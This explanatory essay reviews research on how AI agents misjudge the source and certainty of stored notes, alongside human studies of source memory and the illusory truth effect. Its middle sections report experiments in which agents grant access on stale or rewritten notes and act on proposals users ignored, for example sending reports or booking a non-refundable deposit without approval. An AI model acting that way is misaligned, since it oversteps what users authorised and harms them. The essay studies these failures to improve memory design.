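Claude therefore relied partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether "bread" was a sensible answer. The ability is fragile. In a related test, Claude noticed and named a concept inserted into its activations about 20 per cent of the time.

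G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer for it with "Haggis is". The model could then report that somebody else had written the opening. When they replaced its stored processing of the question with its processing of a request to describe haggis, the text of the answer stayed the same, but the model stopped reporting the insertion. In four of the five topics they tested, the probability of such a report fell below 1 per cent. The reverse swap made the model disown answers it had written.

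Models sometimes notice such insertions when nobody has altered their activations. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as an answer favouring blockbuster games when the model usually prefers indie games. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned an answer it had given. More detailed prompting raised detection to 95 per cent for text inserted into its reasoning. However, warning models about insertions beforehand also made them more likely to disown their own text.

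Models often returned to their usual preference without identifying the insertion. Claude did this in 28 per cent of cases when the inserted text was a complete earlier answer. In a separate test with ordinary conversations, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the models' turns and asked the models to continue, and they almost never mentioned that anything was wrong. A direct question helps, as it did with the familiar names in Jacoby's work, but agents are seldom asked one while they are working.

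### A note from an earlier session

When a session ends, the agent loses its activations, and its weights remain unchanged. A saved note contains the words the model wrote but not the processing that produced them. If a later session loads "the client probably prefers Friday delivery", the model processes the sentence afresh, just as it would if the client had typed it.

Unlike the clerk, the agent cannot remember the occasion by thinking harder. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' awareness, calls a model's recognition of its own text "amnesic authorship attribution" because the model relies on regularities in the text, not on recall.

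The agent can then judge a note's source only by its label, position and style. The label is the easiest to use, but it may be missing or wrong, as when an agent stores its own proposal as the user's instruction.

Where a text appears can also mislead a model about who wrote it. In a conversation, the model's words appear in turns marked as its own, but a memory system may paste a retrieved note into the prompt, next to instructions, documents and search results. G. and Lindsey give some evidence that position matters. They measured how uncertain five models were about the next word while reading various texts, and each model was least uncertain when reading its own. For Llama 3.1 70B, this difference was largest when the text appeared in the model's own turn. After the first stage of its training as an assistant, OLMo 3 showed the difference only in its own turns, but after later stages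 it showed it in other positions too. G. and Lindsey did not test agents whose words are mixed with files and tool outputs.

Style is the only clue that is always present in the text, and some models can use it. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed Llama 3.1 70B single-sentence summaries of news articles, without the conversations that had produced them. The model attributed its own summaries to itself with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, and almost never did so with summaries written by people. But it was about as likely to attribute to itself summaries written by a version of Llama that had not been trained as an assistant as it was its own. It also failed to recognize its own work when the style was not its usual one. When G. had told it to write as a pirate, the probability that it later attributed the summary to itself was 0.05.

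The model recognised text that it might have written. A person who rereads a report they helped to draft and thinks it is "the sort of thing I would say" is making the same kind of judgement, but can often then remember writing it.

Models have done worse in other tests. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most models scored below a 90 per cent baseline when judging whether a text was their own. They rarely answered "yes", and they did little better than chance when choosing which of ten models had written a text. Their tendency to answer "no" resembles the bias towards "external" in Ranjan's delayed test. Results like G.'s may therefore depend on the model, the texts and the wording of the question.

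Apparent self-recognition can also depend on superficial clues. Wang and colleagues gave models records of attempts to fix software and asked whether they had written them. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim the successful attempts as their own. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all of the records, including most of its own successes. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags, which the testing software had left in some records, as a sign that it had not written the text. Removing the tags changed its answers.

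*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found a direction in the activations of a small Llama model that controlled its claims of authorship. They could adjust it to make the model accept or deny having written arbitrary texts.

An agent's notes are hard to recognize by style. The client, the clerk or any language model could have written a four-word note such as "Client prefers Friday delivery". Consolidation may remove any distinctive style, particularly if a different model rewrites the notes. An agent could also mistake a client's email for its own writing if the client drafted it with the same model.

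### The weight of an earlier answer

Models treat answers differently when the answers appear to be their own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second message then gave the model advice from a fictitious second model and let it change its answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the trials, and in the rest the experimenters had replaced it with "xx".

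Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when that answer was hidden from it, and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 85 and 39 per cent. The model was also more confident when its first answer was visible. When the second message contained no advice, it was overconfident by about 21 percentage points with the answer visible, and almost perfectly calibrated with it hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also less likely to change a visible answer.

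Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was simply copying the answer in front of it. They asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the planted answer 74.5 per cent of the time, so it was still using the question. In another version, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. Seeing the answer then no longer made the model less likely to switch, and it switched in about a third of trials whether or not the answer was visible.

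The model therefore gave a visible answer more weight because it treated the answer as its own. Kumaran and colleagues see a parallel with people, who also favour options they have already chosen. They suggest that an earlier answer stands in for the evidence that led to it. This may be sensible for someone who has forgotten the evidence but trusts their earlier judgement. In this experiment, though, the model could have worked out the answer again, and seeing its first attempt gave it no new information about the city.

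*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a related bias in how models assess quality. Models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

If an agent reading its notes mistakes its Friday guess for the client's request, it may follow the guess as an instruction. If it recognises the guess as its own, it may still trust it too much, although Kumaran and colleagues tested answers within one conversation, not notes from an earlier one.

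Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, ran a small test of whether labels protect a model from misleading summaries. Each record's label gave its type and the record it came from. A model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly from the original records. The score fell to 34 after they added one summary that contradicted the original, labelled as an assistant's summary of it, and to 32, the same as guessing, with five copies. The model had only half a billion parameters and often changed its answer when the options were reordered, so a larger one might make better use of the labels.

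## How notes lose their source and their uncertainty

People who hear a claim together with a reason to doubt it may later remember the claim but forget the reason. Psychologists have studied this in persuasion since the 1940s. This forgetting usually takes days or weeks, but a memory system that rewrites an AI agent's notes can drop the reason in one step.

### A message that outlasts the doubt

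During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues surveyed American soldiers either five days or nine weeks after watching an army propaganda film. Viewers differed more from non-viewers after nine weeks than after five days, and Hovland called this delayed change a sleeper effect. According to Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, he first explained the effect by proposing that people forget who sent the message. Later tests showed that people could still name the untrustworthy source, so he proposed instead that they had stopped connecting it with the message.

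Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets in which people received a message along with a reason to doubt it, such as an untrustworthy author or a disclaimer. Between the first test and a later one, their views moved towards the message by 0.08 standard deviations. The views of people who had received no message moved just as far, so on average the doubted messages did not gain influence. The influence of messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations over the same kind of interval, which is the main reason the gap between trusted and doubted messages narrowed.

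A real gain of about 0.25 appeared when the reason for doubt came after the message and people had been able or motivated to think the message through. In an experiment by Mazursky and Schul, people imagined themselves driving an advertised car. The advertisement's influence later rose by 0.77 standard deviations if they did this before reading a disclaimer and by 0.12 if they did it afterwards, though both estimates are imprecise. In the 11 data sets with a suitable memory test, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people recalled the reason for doubt.

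In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues, 2005), 32 younger and 32 older adults read health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel". After each claim, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen for a second and a half. People saw some claims and their labels once and others three times. Half an hour or three days later, they said whether each claim had been true, false or not on the list. The table gives the percentage of "false" claims that people remembered as true.

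| | Warned once | Warned three times |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, after half an hour | 28 | 17 |
| Older adults, after three days | 28 | 40 |
| Younger adults, after three days | 24 | 14 |

After half an hour, repeated warnings helped the older adults, so they must have stored the verdicts. Three days later, the repeated claims still felt familiar, but their memory of the verdicts had faded, and Skurnik and colleagues argue that people then took familiarity as a sign of truth. Younger adults remembered enough of the verdicts to still benefit from repetition after three days.

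In a second experiment, some people saw claims twice with question marks, then learned on the third showing that they were false. Twenty minutes later, the older adults in this group remembered 35 per cent of those claims as true, compared with 24 per cent of false claims they had seen only once. Seeing the claims without a verdict had strengthened their memory of the claims but not their memory that the claims were false.

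It is safer to conclude that people can forget a verdict sooner than the claim it belongs to than that warnings generally do harm. Skurnik and colleagues compared three warnings with one, but never with no warning, and they divided their 32 older adults between the two delays. The Shaping Tomorrow's World blog post *Qualifying the Familiarity Backfire Effect* describes a later experiment in which corrections were less effective when they were short and after long delays, but belief in the claims stayed below its starting level.

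### What a rewrite removes

Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether something similar happens to agents in *Manufactured Confidence*. In the test scenarios, a user mentions in passing that Alice, a fictional employee, has become an administrator, and a memory system stores the remark. In a later session, an agent reads the stored note and decides whether Alice may use various resources. It can grant a request, deny it or refer it to someone else. Alice is actually a viewer, the lowest of four access levels, so the agent makes an error whenever it grants a request that needs a higher level. Kwon chose access control because it makes an agent's reliance on a note easy to see, and does not recommend managing access this way.

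Two memory products that use a language model to extract facts from conversations, mem0 and LangMem, turned the remark into a free-standing fact every time. From a rambling message that included "Alice made admin last Friday", mem0 produced "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." A third system, which stored every message word for word, never did this. Kwon also tried four different models as mem0's extractor, and each stored at least four of five versions of the remark as a confident assertion.

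Kwon describes the original remarks as hedged, but the five that the paper prints contain no "probably" or "I think". The main measure counted a note as a flat fact if it gave Alice's level without attributing the claim to anyone. So the two products mostly removed the speaker and the offhand setting. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, used real hedges. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a flat fact for 11 of 12 fictional people and dropped the attribution from all 12 attributed claims, but it never turned a "probably" into a flat fact. Zep also kept the original message, so in principle an agent could have checked it.

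A note without a source resembles the case in the multinomial model of source monitoring where d, the probability of remembering the source, is 0. The agent has the full claim but no record of who made it. Unless the original text survives somewhere the agent can search, it can only guess the source from what such notes usually contain. In a store of facts about users, the natural guess is that a user confirmed the claim.

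Notes can also mislead an agent even if everyone was honest and accurate at the time. Kwon wrote sessions in which Alice's promotion came up early and unrelated conversation followed. In half of them, someone later mentioned that Alice was a viewer again. In the rest, the change happened in a session that the agent never saw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then made decisions on 16 requests in each condition.

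| Alice's level changed | Wrongly granted, mem0 | Wrongly granted, LangMem |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session | 0% | 0% |
| In a session the agent never saw | 69% | 75% |

The difference between 69 and 75 per cent is a single request. When the correction was in the session, both products updated the note properly, so their consolidation was not simply careless. Without it, they had nothing to update from. The agent could not have known that Alice's level had changed, but it could have noticed that its only evidence was an old remark, and asked. Both notes made this harder. The mem0 note gave the date of the promotion but didn't show whether anyone had checked Alice's level since. The LangMem note kept the phrase "last week", which means little without the date of the note.

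Kwon did not repeat the stale sessions with the word-for-word store, so it is unclear how much of the error in them came from rewriting. In the earlier test with the passing remark, keeping the original wording, including its casual tone, stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from wrongly granting any requests. The other four models still wrongly granted 72 per cent, the same share as with mem0's rewritten notes.

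### Confident wording and named sources

Rewriting a remark can remove both its source and its uncertainty. To find out which loss matters more, Kwon bypassed the memory systems and put the false claim about Alice directly into the agent's prompt, separately varying its source and how confidently it was stated. The table shows the percentage of requests wrongly granted.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
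|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, no source | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Confident, "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Confident, "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged, "a user thinks" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that believes Alice is an administrator scores 81 per cent on this mix of requests. Kwon concludes that the agents respond to confidence and ignore the source. The evidence that they respond to confidence is strong, since every hedge reduced every model's errors, but the evidence that they ignore the source is weaker. A confident claim with no source already produced the maximum score, so naming an official record could not have raised it. Attributing the claim to a user could have lowered the score, and did so substantially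 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but it made almost no difference for the other four models. This suggests that adding the missing source to those four models' notes would not have prevented the error. Responding to confidence would also make agents easier to mislead deliberately, because a false claim can be worded as confidently as a true one.

The scores are also identical partly because Kwon ran the models at temperature 0, where a model picks its most probable next word and so should give the same answer each time. When Kwon repeated the comparison with three of the models at a more random setting, confident claims still produced far more errors than hedged ones. The percentages apply only to these constructed requests and do not estimate how often agents make such errors at work.

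A simple tendency to say yes cannot explain the results. In another test, Alice was an administrator, but the prompt described her as a viewer. When the description was confident, three models denied all her legitimate requests. When it was hedged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 70B referred the requests, while GPT-4o mini still denied them.

How much a hedge helps depends on the decision. Kwon gave agents an inflated figure for a project's remaining budget and asked them to approve or reject expenses. When the figure was stated confidently, every model wrongly approved 38 per cent of the requests, whatever the figure's source. Adding "probably" reduced this to 5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only to 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and made no difference to GPT-4o mini or Qwen. Models may consider an approximate budget good enough to act on, but not a probable clearance. Stating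 that nobody had reconciled the figure with the accounts reduced errors to between 0 and 5 per cent.

Kwon then compared ten wordings of the claim about Alice. "Probably", "may" and "might" worked best, with average error rates between 0 and 13 per cent depending on the model. Phrases such as "this has not been confirmed" had error rates of 0 to 27 per cent. Hearsay was the weakest kind of hedge, at 27 to 54 per cent, and "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. The newer GPT-5.4 had an error rate of only 5 per cent on hearsay, but its smaller version had one of 41 per cent.

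The models' written explanations suggest two different failures. When GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B granted requests because Alice was "reportedly" an administrator, none of their explanations treated the word as a reason for doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations mentioned the doubt in 18 of 19 cases, but it granted the request anyway. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, and Kwon identified the doubts by searching for keywords. If the explanations are accurate, though, better wording would help the first two models, while Claude would need a stricter rule about when to act.

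### An "unverified" tag, a warning and a second source

If rewriting makes a claim sound too certain, an obvious remedy is to tag it as, say, "unverified". Kwon tested this on notes that overstated Alice's level and on notes that gave it correctly. A useful tag would stop the agent from acting on the wrong notes without making it refer decisions it could make from the correct ones.

| Model | Wrong grants, no tag | Wrong grants, with tag | Needless referrals, correct note with tag |
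|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The two Claude models heeded the tag but made many needless referrals as a result. The other three mostly ignored it. No model could have done well on both measures, because correct and incorrect notes carried the same tag. The tag could change how cautious an agent was, but it couldn't help it tell which notes were correct.

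A stronger warning described the note as unreliable and instructed the agents to refer any decision that depended on it. This eliminated the wrong grants for all five models, but it also made them refer every decision when the note was correct, because the note was their only evidence of Alice's level.

GPT-4o mini ignored the tag but made no errors when the claim itself was worded "recorded but never verified". Kwon argues that a model can separate a tag from a confident sentence and act on the sentence alone, whereas doubt within the claim is harder to ignore. This is plausible, but the tests also differed in other wording, so they do not show that the position of the doubt caused the difference.

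The remedy is to preserve uncertainty when writing the note. Kwon told the extracting model to keep any hedge or attribution and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45 to 10 per cent, and referrals rose from 35 to 70 per cent. Notes from confident, authoritative statements stayed confident, and agents acted on them without errors or needless referrals. Skurnik and colleagues made a similar suggestion for people, which was to build the warning into the claim. "X is bad for your arthritis" is safer than "It is not true that X is good for your arthritis" because a reader who forgets the beginning of the second sentence may remember only that X is good for arthritis.

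An agent cannot tell from careful wording alone whether an old note is still true, so it needs other evidence. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer, and told them to check the note against it. They granted the legitimate requests, wrongly granted none, and referred none. They also followed the directory when the note was worded confidently and came without a warning. The directory was always right, and the prompt described it as authoritative, so the test does not cover disagreements between two fallible sources.

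A second source also has to be independent. In the delivery example, asking the client would provide new evidence, but another note repeating the guess about Fridays would not.

### Proposals that nobody accepted

Kwon's scenarios begin with something a user said, while Chen and colleagues studied claims that began with the assistant. This makes their experiment closer to a reality-monitoring error. In one of their scenarios, the assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version, the user makes this the default. In another, the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The assistant should accept straight away in the first version and ask the user in the second.

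The design has three more versions. In one, the user accepts the arrangement only for friends from a painting class. In another, the user agrees at first but later changes the arrangement, and in the last, the assistant never makes the offer. Chen and colleagues wrote 160 such scenarios and spread them over histories of 18 sessions, keeping the later request the same in every version. An agent gets credit for a matched pair only if it handles both the accepted and the ignored version correctly, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. People who independently judged the cases agreed with the answer key 88 per cent of the time.

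Of the ignored proposals that Hermes and OpenJarvis stored, they recorded 86 to 100 per cent as confirmed information or user facts. This earlier figure excludes the many ignored proposals they did not store.

| Agent and model | Accepted proposals stored | Ignored proposals stored | Stored ignored proposals recorded as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen3.8-Flash | 89% | 65% | 97% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek-Flash | 62% | 22% | 86% |
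| OpenJarvis, Qwen3.8-Flash | 41% | 41% | 98% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek-Flash | 28% | 29% | 100% |

The share of all ignored proposals that ended up as facts ranged from about 19 to 63 per cent (the product of the last two columns). Hermes stored accepted proposals more often than ignored ones, so the user's reply had some influence on what it kept. OpenJarvis stored both equally often. It extracts facts from one turn at a time and has no way to record whether the user agreed.

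With Qwen3.8-Flash, turning memory on made Hermes 14 percentage points more likely to carry out a proposal the user had ignored, and OpenJarvis 11 points more likely. It also reduced unnecessary questions about arrangements users had accepted, by 24 points for Hermes and 12 for OpenJarvis. Memory made both agents more likely to act, whether or not the user had agreed.

In one case, LangMem recorded an assistant's suggestion as the user's preference. The assistant had suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when their passport would expire. LangMem stored a preference for author-narrated audiobooks and added that the user had chosen one. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models bought the author-narrated version without checking, and Qwen3.8-Flash described this as the user's preference.

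Memory products differ in how often they record an assistant's ignored proposal as the user's preference. In a separate test with 40 scenarios, of the ignored proposals it retained, LangMem recorded 77 per cent as general preferences, compared with 84 per cent for accepted ones. The figures for mem0 were 10 and 83 per cent. Kwon's finding that mem0 always produced a flat fact is compatible with this, because Kwon's remarks came from users, who are normally a good source of facts about their colleagues. Taking a user's word too readily is a different error from mistaking the assistant's suggestion for the user's, and a system can make one without the other.

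Giving the models the complete conversation history did not solve the problem either. With it, GPT-5.4-mini handled 9 per cent of the matched pairs correctly, Qwen3.8-Flash 14 per cent, DeepSeek-Flash 7 per cent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 3 per cent. All four did better with LangMem's notes, despite the information those notes left out. In one scenario, an assistant had offered to send market reports to clients without the user's approval, and the user's reply had ignored the offer. When the user later mentioned that a report was drafted, all four models sent it. Chen and colleagues deleted the user's earlier reply and retested three of the models, which still sent the report. The evidence that the user had not agreed had therefore played no part in the original decision, even though it was in the context window.

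Adding more text about a proposal could make matters worse. With mem0's notes, Qwen3.8-Flash carried out 26 per cent of the ignored proposals. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals, the rate rose to 53 per cent, and when they also added whether the user had accepted, it fell to 29 per cent. Three models had asked the user before booking a campsite with a non-refundable $95 deposit, but all three booked it after the experimenters added only the text of the earlier proposal. The older adults in Skurnik's second experiment were also worse off for seeing a claim repeatedly without its verdict. But their memory of the verdict had probably faded, whereas the text added for the models never included the user's response.

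Chen and colleagues therefore built a ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and the supporting part of the conversation. Before the agent takes a consequential action, the system checks the action against the ledger and the original conversation. With the full history available, the ledger and checks raised the share of pairs that DeepSeek-Flash handled correctly from 6 to 56 per cent, and Qwen3.8-Flash's share from 13 to 49. Part of the gain came from the checks. When a version with the same checks used notes from the memory system MemOS instead of the ledger, DeepSeek-Flash scored 27 per cent, compared with 44 with the ledger. In the same comparison, the ledger made no reliable difference for Qwen3.8-Flash.

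The ledger works best when users clearly accept or ignore a proposal, but they often do neither. Chen and colleagues examined 395 assistant proposals in real chatbot conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7 per cent of them and ignored 24 per cent. In 41 per cent of cases, they carried on with the proposed activity without saying yes. For a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues wrote replies of this kind. In one, the assistant offers to register the user for in-person sessions, and the user asks for the schedule and address. That reply supports registering the user this time, but leaves open whether the assistant should do so again.

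## Why repeated statements seem truer to people

In Skurnik's study, older adults saw each claim labelled true or false, then forgot the label but still found the claim familiar. Most claims in daily life have no such label, and people still find them truer when they see them again, even if they remember exactly where they first read them.

### The standard experiment

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) was the first paper to report the illusory truth effect. People read 60 plausible but obscure statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and rated their confidence that each one was true or false. The statements included true ones, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and false ones, such as "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (it is a rodent). Some statements appeared in all three sessions. Ratings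 rose for these repeated statements, whether true or false, and stayed the same for the rest.

Researchers now usually run the experiment in two phases. People first read a set of statements while doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The effect is the average truth rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones.

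*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 such comparisons from 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated an average effect of g = 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, which lets researchers compare studies that use different rating scales. If people's average ratings on a six-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.67, a g of 0.37 is a difference of about a quarter of a point. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will be higher than one of a new statement about 60 per cent of the time.

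The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average effect, and individual effects vary far more. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 for the underlying effects. If these effects follow a bell curve, repetition would make statements seem less true in about one comparison in five.

The average is only approximate. There were fewer small studies with weak or negative results than there should have been, probably because some went unpublished. Ye and colleagues corrected for this, but the correction is less accurate when effects vary this much. Of the 366 comparisons, 136 lacked a standard deviation, so they filled it in from other studies. Depending on the values they used, the average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, had abandoned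 a similar plan because so many papers lacked these figures. They warned that the papers that report them may be more precise, so borrowing their figures could make the effect look too large.

### What changes the size of the effect

Ye and colleagues also compared studies that differed in method. Four features made a difference in their main analysis.

| Feature | Condition | g | 95% interval | Comparisons |
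|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task at first exposure | Judging truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| | Unrelated task | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| | Passive reading or listening | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Cue about a statement's truth | Cue that it is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| | No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| | Cue that it is true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| Type of statement | Standard statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
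| | News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| | Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| Time per statement at first exposure | 5 seconds or less | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.52 | 77 |
| | More than 5 seconds | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.63 | 92 |
| | Reader's own pace | 0.34 | 0.26 to 0.43 | 179 |

These are plain averages for each group of studies. When Ye and colleagues held the other features constant, judging truth at first exposure reduced the effect by 0.46 compared with passive reading and by 0.32 compared with an unrelated task. People who have to judge a statement may use what they know about it. They may also remember their first answer and try to be consistent, so repetition would do little to change it. Individual studies suggest that the protection wears off after about two days.

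On average, cues that a statement was false reversed the effect, so that people judged the repeated statements less true than new ones. With other features held constant, such cues lowered the effect by 0.66 compared with no cue. Telling people after a delay that a statement was false lowered it by 1.12, telling them at once by 0.91, attributing the statement to an unreliable source by 0.73, and wording such as "it is unlikely that" by 0.57. Labels such as "disputed by fact-checkers" made no reliable difference. Each of these figures is based on between 2 and 16 comparisons, so their order could easily change. Ye and colleagues also had too few studies to test combinations of features, including a cue that a statement was false followed by a long delay, the conditions under which Skurnik's older adults made their errors.

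The other two features are less certain. Headline studies often used items that people could recognise as true or false, and readers may be warier of anything that looks like a social media post. The effect of longer reading time weakened or disappeared under different assumptions about the missing data.

General warnings that some statements would be false made no reliable difference, nor did most other features.

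| Feature | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| General warning before first exposure | Given 0.34; not given 0.44 |
| General warning before the test | Given 0.38; not given 0.37 |
| Delay | None 0.46; same day 0.33; up to a week 0.36; longer 0.25 |
| Wording when repeated | Identical 0.36; same meaning in other words 0.63 |
| Presentation | Written 0.38; spoken 0.30; both 0.32 |
| Who judges | Same people judge repeated and new statements 0.38; separate groups 0.17 |
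| Time to answer | 5 seconds or less 0.42; more than 5 seconds 0.27; unlimited 0.37 |
| Answer format | True or false 0.43; rating scale 0.36; slider 0.23 |
| Points on the scale | Odd number 0.30; even number 0.40 |
| Actual truth | True 0.46; false 0.33; impossible to verify 0.31 |
| Setting | Online 0.40; face to face 0.31 |

Some of these comparisons rest on too little data to rule out a real difference. Only five involved separate groups, for example, and their interval runs from −0.28 to 0.61. Many papers also did not say whether participants received a warning. Ye and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found that explicit warnings at first exposure helped, and suggest that a warning adds little when people already have to judge whether each statement is true. The share of true statements in a study made no difference either. All the features together explained about 37 per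 cent of the variation between studies.

### More repetitions and longer delays

Ye and colleagues left out studies in which people saw a statement more than once before the test. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, 51 people in the first experiment and 57 in the second rated the statements from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

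| Earlier exposures | Rating, first experiment | Rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure raised truth ratings by 0.62 points, and the next 26 together raised them by another 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic because ratings correlated more closely with the logarithm of the number of exposures plus one than with the number itself. But they compared the logarithm only with a straight line, and the ratings level off faster than a logarithm would. On a logarithmic curve, the next 26 exposures would have added nearly four times as much as the first. Hassan and Barber also found no reliable difference between 9, 18 and 27 exposures. All the repetitions came in a single session of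 about an hour, and repetitions spread over weeks might have more effect.

Earlier evidence on delay was contradictory. Most of it came from comparing studies that also differed in other ways, and the few experiments that varied the delay disagreed. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, therefore tested the same people four times. Their study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before they collected any data. People sorted 64 statements by topic, then rated 16 of them alongside 16 new ones immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. No statement appeared in more than one test. The analysis included 567 people, 507 of whom completed all four tests.

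| Delay | Repeated | New | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

Ratings ran from 1 to 7. After a month, the effect remained but was only about a fifth of its initial size. Overall, 85 per cent of people rated repeated statements higher on average, so the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people. This study is better evidence about delay than the averages from Ye and colleagues, because only the delay changed between tests. However, a rise of 0.14 points for an obscure fact is small, and a higher rating does not show that anyone would act on the claim.

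### Ease of processing and links in memory

The most common explanation is processing fluency. People process a repeated statement more easily than a new one. In daily life, statements that are easy to process tend to be true, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. They mistakenly make the same inference when the ease comes only from having seen the statement before.

People also judge statements truer when something other than repetition makes them easier to process, such as a clear typeface or easily understood speech. Experimenters have reversed the illusory truth effect by giving people practice in which the statements that were easier to process tended to be false. This strongly supports the theory, because it suggests that people learn to associate ease with truth and can unlearn the association.

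One version of the theory, in which people discount the feeling of ease when they notice its cause, fits the evidence on delay less well. Under this version, the effect should be weakest immediately after reading, when the repetition is most obvious, but Henderson and colleagues found that it was strongest then.

According to Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom's referential theory, a statement seems truer when it activates more memories and when those memories fit together better. For example, "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" activates whatever a person has stored about capybaras and marsupials. Reading the statement links the two ideas in memory, so they fit together better on a second reading and the statement seems truer.

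Under this theory, meaning matters more than exact wording, so a paraphrase should make a statement seem truer about as much as an identical repetition does. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two, although they had only 16 comparisons with paraphrases. Fluency can also explain this result, since an idea may be easier to process the second time even in new words. The theory also implies that repeating the same words in contradictory statements should not make them seem truer, because the links would conflict.

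The two theories are compatible. Hassan and Barber treat fluency as a result of well-connected memories, so the referential theory may explain where fluency comes from. Both theories fit the flattening curve if each repetition does less than the one before to strengthen the links or ease processing. Ye and colleagues chose their features for practical reasons and warn that their results are not evidence for one theory over another.

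### Familiarity without the source

Remembering the source of a statement does not necessarily protect people from the illusory truth effect. In the false-fame experiment, people who remembered that a name was on the list could tell that the person was not famous, but someone who remembers reading a statement about capybaras in an experiment cannot tell from that whether it is true. According to *Misattribution Errors in Alzheimer's Disease* (Mitchell, Sullivan and colleagues, 2006), Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) found that the effect occurred even when people recognised nearly all the statements they had read.

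Memory for the source does matter if the source indicates whether a statement is true. When Begg and colleagues told people which statements were false, people later judged those statements true more often than new ones. The explanation is that familiarity and recollection act separately. Suppose a person recalls a statement's label with probability R and answers accordingly. Otherwise, familiarity leads them to answer "true" with probability F. Then:

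P("true", if labelled true) = R + (1 − R)·F

P("true", if labelled false) = (1 − R)·F

The difference between the two is R, so researchers can estimate how often people recall the label from their answers alone.

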